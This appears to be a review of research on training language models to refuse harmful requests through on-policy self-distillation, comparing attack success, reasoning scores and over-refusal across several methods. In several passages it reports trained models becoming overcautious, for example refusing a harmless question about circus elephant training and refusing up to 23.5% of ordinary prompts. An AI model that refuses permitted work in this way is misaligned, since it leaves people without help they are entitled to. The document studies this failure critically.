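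*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called OPSA, in which the teacher is a copy of the starting model with an extra instruction. For harmful prompts, the instruction allows only a brief refusal. For harmless prompts, it asks for a complete answer and forbids refusals and disclaimers.

The researchers compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which runs SFT on refusals the model wrote before training, and with SFT on SafeChain, whose responses come from a larger model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All three methods used prompts from SafeChain and trained all the weights. In the table, ASR is the average over three sets of harmful requests, and reasoning is the average score on five tests of maths, science and coding.

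| Model | ASR before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Reasoning before | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.90% | 46.71% | 19.02% | 15.42% | 51.72% | 39.05% | 44.32% | 47.98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.17% | 40.53% | 13.84% | 3.92% | 71.42% | 66.31% | 67.78% | 72.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.33% | 34.00% | 1.12% | 1.92% | 84.04% | 84.26% | 83.31% | 86.58% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 73.30% | 51.05% | 42.02% | 32.33% | 61.23% | 59.80% | 57.61% | 60.94% |
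| R1-Distill 8B | 54.83% | 34.41% | 10.02% | 8.76% | 73.00% | 69.52% | 71.06% | 71.76% |

OPSA had a lower ASR than ThinkSafe on four of the five models and better reasoning on all five. It also caused less over-refusal on every model except Qwen3-1.7B, which refused 11.86% of harmless prompts after OPSA and 4.61% after ThinkSafe. Some of that model's large safety gain from OPSA therefore probably came from extra caution. On Qwen3-8B, ThinkSafe removed nearly all harmful compliance, and OPSA's advantage was mainly in reasoning.

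Fu and colleagues attribute these gains to on-policy data, but OPSA and ThinkSafe also differ in other ways. OPSA trains on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas ThinkSafe uses ordinary SFT. OPSA's teacher also gets an instruction for harmless prompts, which the model that writes ThinkSafe's responses does not. Piskorz and colleagues found that who wrote the text made only a modest difference when a model learned from a teacher's full probabilities. Training on a teacher's full probabilities over ThinkSafe's saved responses would help separate these explanations.

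The choice of instruction made a large difference. Fu and colleagues generated 30 candidate instructions and measured each one's flip rate, the share of harmful prompts for which adding it turned an unsafe response into a safe one. With Qwen3-0.6B, a mild instruction had a flip rate of 11% and the strictest had 77.5%. In small training runs, the model's ASR on HarmBench was 73.0% with the mild instruction and 5.1% with the strictest. The paper's figures also show refusals on a set of ordinary harmless prompts rising from 0.3% to 23.5%, an increase in over-refusal that its text does not describe. The other two models in this test showed the same pattern.

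By comparison, the direction of the KL divergence hardly mattered. OPSA's default loss is an even mixture of forward and reverse KL. On Qwen3-0.6B, average ASR was 15.42% with the mixture, 13.55% with reverse KL alone and 11.83% with forward KL alone. Over-refusal followed the opposite order, at 6.41% with the mixture, 8.49% with reverse KL and 10.25% with forward KL. Much of the difference may be chance, since one would expect the mixture to fall between its two parts, and it falls outside them on both measures.

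OPSA protected most consistently against prefilling, an attack that forces a response to begin with compliant words. The attack succeeded less often than with ThinkSafe on all five models, falling from 3.8% to zero on Qwen3-1.7B and from 14.3% to 3.6% on the 1.5B R1 model. That fits the idea that a model trained on its own bad openings learns to recover from them. Against PAIR, where another model keeps revising the request, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models.

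### When the instructions make the teacher too cautious

A refusal instruction can change more than refusals. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. The teacher was a copy of the model with a constitution (a written set of safety principles) in its prompt, and the loss was reverse KL.

The trained Qwen3-VL-4B was much safer on several benchmarks but less useful. On one benchmark, its answers won only 25% of helpfulness comparisons with the original model's, where 50% would be an even match. They were shorter, less varied and more formulaic. Asked about how circuses train elephants, the original model described the methods and explained why they are abusive. The trained model opened with "can't help with that" and offered to recommend sanctuaries.

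Wen and colleagues trace the failure here to the teacher, whose responses became short and cautious once it had the constitution in its prompt. Reverse KL made this worse by penalising the target model for anything the teacher was unlikely to write. In verifiable reasoning tasks, this kind of training can fail because the model learns shortcuts from the worked answer in the teacher's prompt, but copying doesn't explain this failure, because the responses shared very few words with the constitution. Adding forward KL wherever the teacher was uncertain brought the helpfulness win rate back to 45.86%, but the safety win rate was then only 50.76%, barely different from the original model's.

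They also propose a geometric explanation, in which pressure towards safety affects expressiveness because the two directions are coupled. But they assume this coupling, which is most of what needs explaining.

COPSD addresses this by fine-tuning the teacher before distillation. Some of the training examples pair the constitution with ordinary prompts and the original model's responses, so that the teacher learns not to become terse whenever it sees the constitution. Others use safe responses from frontier models. The original model rewrites these responses, and the researchers sample them to match its usual response lengths. After distillation from this teacher, Qwen3-VL-4B won 77.76% of comparisons on safety and 81.29% on helpfulness.

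The frontier models' responses mean that COPSD is no longer purely self-distillation, and they could account for some of the gain. A fairer comparison is with ordinary on-policy distillation from a teacher that had a similar round of SFT without the constitution. That comparison gave win rates of 62.14% and 62.65%. On InternVL-3.5-8B, however, COPSD was better on safety (84.21% against 79.29%) and slightly worse on helpfulness (82.53% against 83.99%).

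The results are also sensitive to how the teacher is prepared. Training it for five epochs instead of two lowered the target model's safety win rate from 77.76% to 55.69%. Leaving out the original model's own responses kept safety about the same but lowered the target model's score on MathVista, a test of visual maths, from 72.70% to 64.60%.

A written policy doesn't always have this effect. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gave text-only chat models a safety policy and also trained with reverse KL. A stronger model wrote requests that would violate the policy. The researchers kept the requests where the policy changes the target model's behaviour most. On these, the model assigned a much higher mean log-likelihood to the response it wrote without the policy in its prompt than to the one it wrote with it.

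| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average ASR | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.52% | 94.4% | 43.79% |
| Policy in the prompt, no training | 19.29% | 85.2% | 44.86% |
| SFT on policy-based safe responses | 8.03% | 81.6% | 38.04% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 6.95% | 88.8% | 44.58% |

The model with the policy in its prompt is essentially the teacher, so the target model became safer than its teacher and less prone to over-refusal. The other two models in the study showed the same pattern. SFT also made the model much safer but reduced its general ability more. However, a stronger model had written the SFT responses, so the comparison again changes both who wrote the responses and the training loss. XSTest would also miss part of the problem Wen and colleagues found, because it measures whether a model answers a harmless question, not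 how fully it answers.

### Which tokens matter and what they cost

Instructing the teacher changes its style as well as its safety, so the loss also trains the target model on differences unrelated to harm. In *EOPSA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that about 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total KL divergence. They classified 71% of these high-divergence tokens as irrelevant to safety; these included punctuation, common words and changes of wording.

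EOPSA trains only on tokens where the teacher would turn away from complying ("But", "Wait"), start checking the request, or use a word such as "illegal". A judge model builds the list of these words for each model family before training. EOPSA used about 7 tokens per response on Qwen3-1.7B, while ordinary self-distillation used 654. The average share of harmful requests that the model handled safely rose from 54.41% before training to 91.15%, compared with 83.48% for ordinary self-distillation. Average reasoning scores were also slightly higher than with ordinary self-distillation, and over-refusal was about the same.

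The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on each kind of token separately.

| Tokens in the loss | Average number per response | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' top choice is the same | 115.17 | 79.27% |
| Common words and punctuation | 1.79 | 75.63% |
| Other changes of wording | 7.13 | 79.12% |
| Turns from complying to refusing | 0.33 | 77.97% |
| Starting to check the request | 0.45 | 89.32% |
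| Words about risk and refusal | 1.14 | 83.94% |

Tokens where the teacher would start checking the request were the most useful, and responses contained fewer than one on average. But training on the kinds of tokens that Liu and colleagues call irrelevant also made the model much safer. Training on common words and punctuation alone raised the safe rate by 21 points. Small differences in a teacher's probabilities evidently carry information about refusing even where the word looks neutral, so a word list can't cleanly separate safety from style.

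In SafeSteer, Li and colleagues restrict the loss differently. They steer the teacher by adding the internal signal for refusal to its state at every token, rather than by giving it an instruction, and they compute the reverse KL over only 50 words typical of refusals. With 100 harmful prompts, the method lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average ASR from 4.59% to 1.48% and left its general abilities nearly unchanged. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ASR fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so over-refusal is an obvious risk, but the main results don't test for it.

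Leaving out most of the vocabulary also changes which probabilities minimize the loss. If there is only one protected word and the teacher gives it a probability of 0.90, $p\log(p/q)$ is lowest when the target model gives that word 0.33 rather than 0.90. The loss therefore lowers the probability of refusal words that the target model already uses often. This may matter little in practice, because the models start with low probabilities for refusal words on the prompts where they comply.

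Liu and colleagues describe a second difficulty with long responses. After the target model has written a few hundred tokens of harmful text, the teacher often continues in the same direction despite its instruction, and training on its probabilities then pushes the target model toward harmful text. EOPSA therefore starts with short responses and allows longer ones once the teacher can turn at least 75% of them safe. In a test without the token filter, this schedule gave a safe rate of 86.11%, compared with 84.21% for a fixed limit of 128 tokens and 82.83% for a fixed limit of 1,024.

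Shorter responses also save computation, which matters because on-policy self-distillation takes much longer than ThinkSafe. On the same amount of data, EOPSA cut the time spent writing responses by 49% and the training time by 28% relative to ordinary self-distillation. The model still has to write the responses even with token filtering, so SFT on saved text will usually take less computation.

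### Keeping refusals through later training

Shang and colleagues tested whether refusals survive fine-tuning on a later task. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned much of its safety during pretraining, from web text its developers had rewritten as safer prose, refusals and educational articles. Models trained this way keep their refusals well under later fine-tuning, but SafeLM is weak at most other things. The researchers wanted to transfer its durable refusals to a model with better general abilities.

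The target model was SmolLM2-1.7B, a base model with ordinary pretraining. It continued prompts from the safety-pretraining data, and the loss gave 70% weight to the reverse KL from SafeLM and 30% to ordinary SFT on chat and safety data. The comparison models also received this SFT. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on GSM8K for one epoch. The table shows the average ASR on four sets of harmful requests before and after this fine-tuning, and the average score on general tests before it.

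| Safety training | Who wrote the distillation text | ASR before | ASR after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety post-training | No distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.00% |
| Distillation from a post-trained teacher | Target model | 1.78% | 15.82% | 48.12% |
| Distillation from SafeLM | Teacher | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.51% |
| Distillation from SafeLM | Target model | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.20% |
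| SafeLM itself, after post-training | No distillation | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.42% |

Maths training raised the ASR by 5.00 points after on-policy distillation from SafeLM, compared with 11.58 points after ordinary safety post-training. All five models looked safe before the maths training. At that point, the model trained on SafeLM's own text looked safer than the post-trained model, but after the maths training it was slightly less safe. A developer who planned to fine-tune further would have ranked these two models in the wrong order if they had relied on a safety test at the end of alignment training.

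The controls show that on-policy data aren't enough without the right teacher. When the target model wrote its own text but learned from a post-trained teacher, it gained no lasting protection. Using SafeLM as the teacher wasn't enough either when SafeLM wrote the text, though this comparison is less clean because the off-policy version used forward KL and the on-policy version used reverse KL. Shang and colleagues argue that the teacher has to correct the target model's own harmful continuations. On harmful prompts, on-policy distillation lowered the probability of several harmful words nearly to SafeLM's level, and off-policy distillation lowered it much less.

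The protection was weaker when the teacher and student came from different model families. SafeLM and Llama use different tokenizers, so distillation required grouping tokens that cover the same stretch of text and comparing the models' probabilities for each group. After GSM8K training, Llama-3.2-3B had an attack success rate of 11.57% with distillation and 18.74% with ordinary safety post-training. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 11.86% and 16.66%. A cruder form of distillation, which paired tokens without aligning the text, gave the 3B model a rate of 23.58%, higher than with ordinary post-training.

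SafeLM also helped a model that processes images. Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct had an ASR of 0% after ordinary safety fine-tuning, but this rose to 33.26% after further training on science questions. With on-policy distillation from SafeLM, its ASR also started at 0% but rose only to 8.82%.

These experiments use only one teacher, and the general tests measure knowledge, reasoning and maths, so they wouldn't detect over-refusal. The protection also weakens when the later data include harmful examples. On a different set of unsafe questions, the distilled SmolLM2 had an ASR of 21.40% after training on GSM8K alone, compared with 38.40% for the post-trained model. When 10% of the data was harmful, the figures were 51.00% and 57.40%, and at 20% or more the advantage disappeared. SafeLM itself stayed at 23.20% when 20% of the data was harmful.
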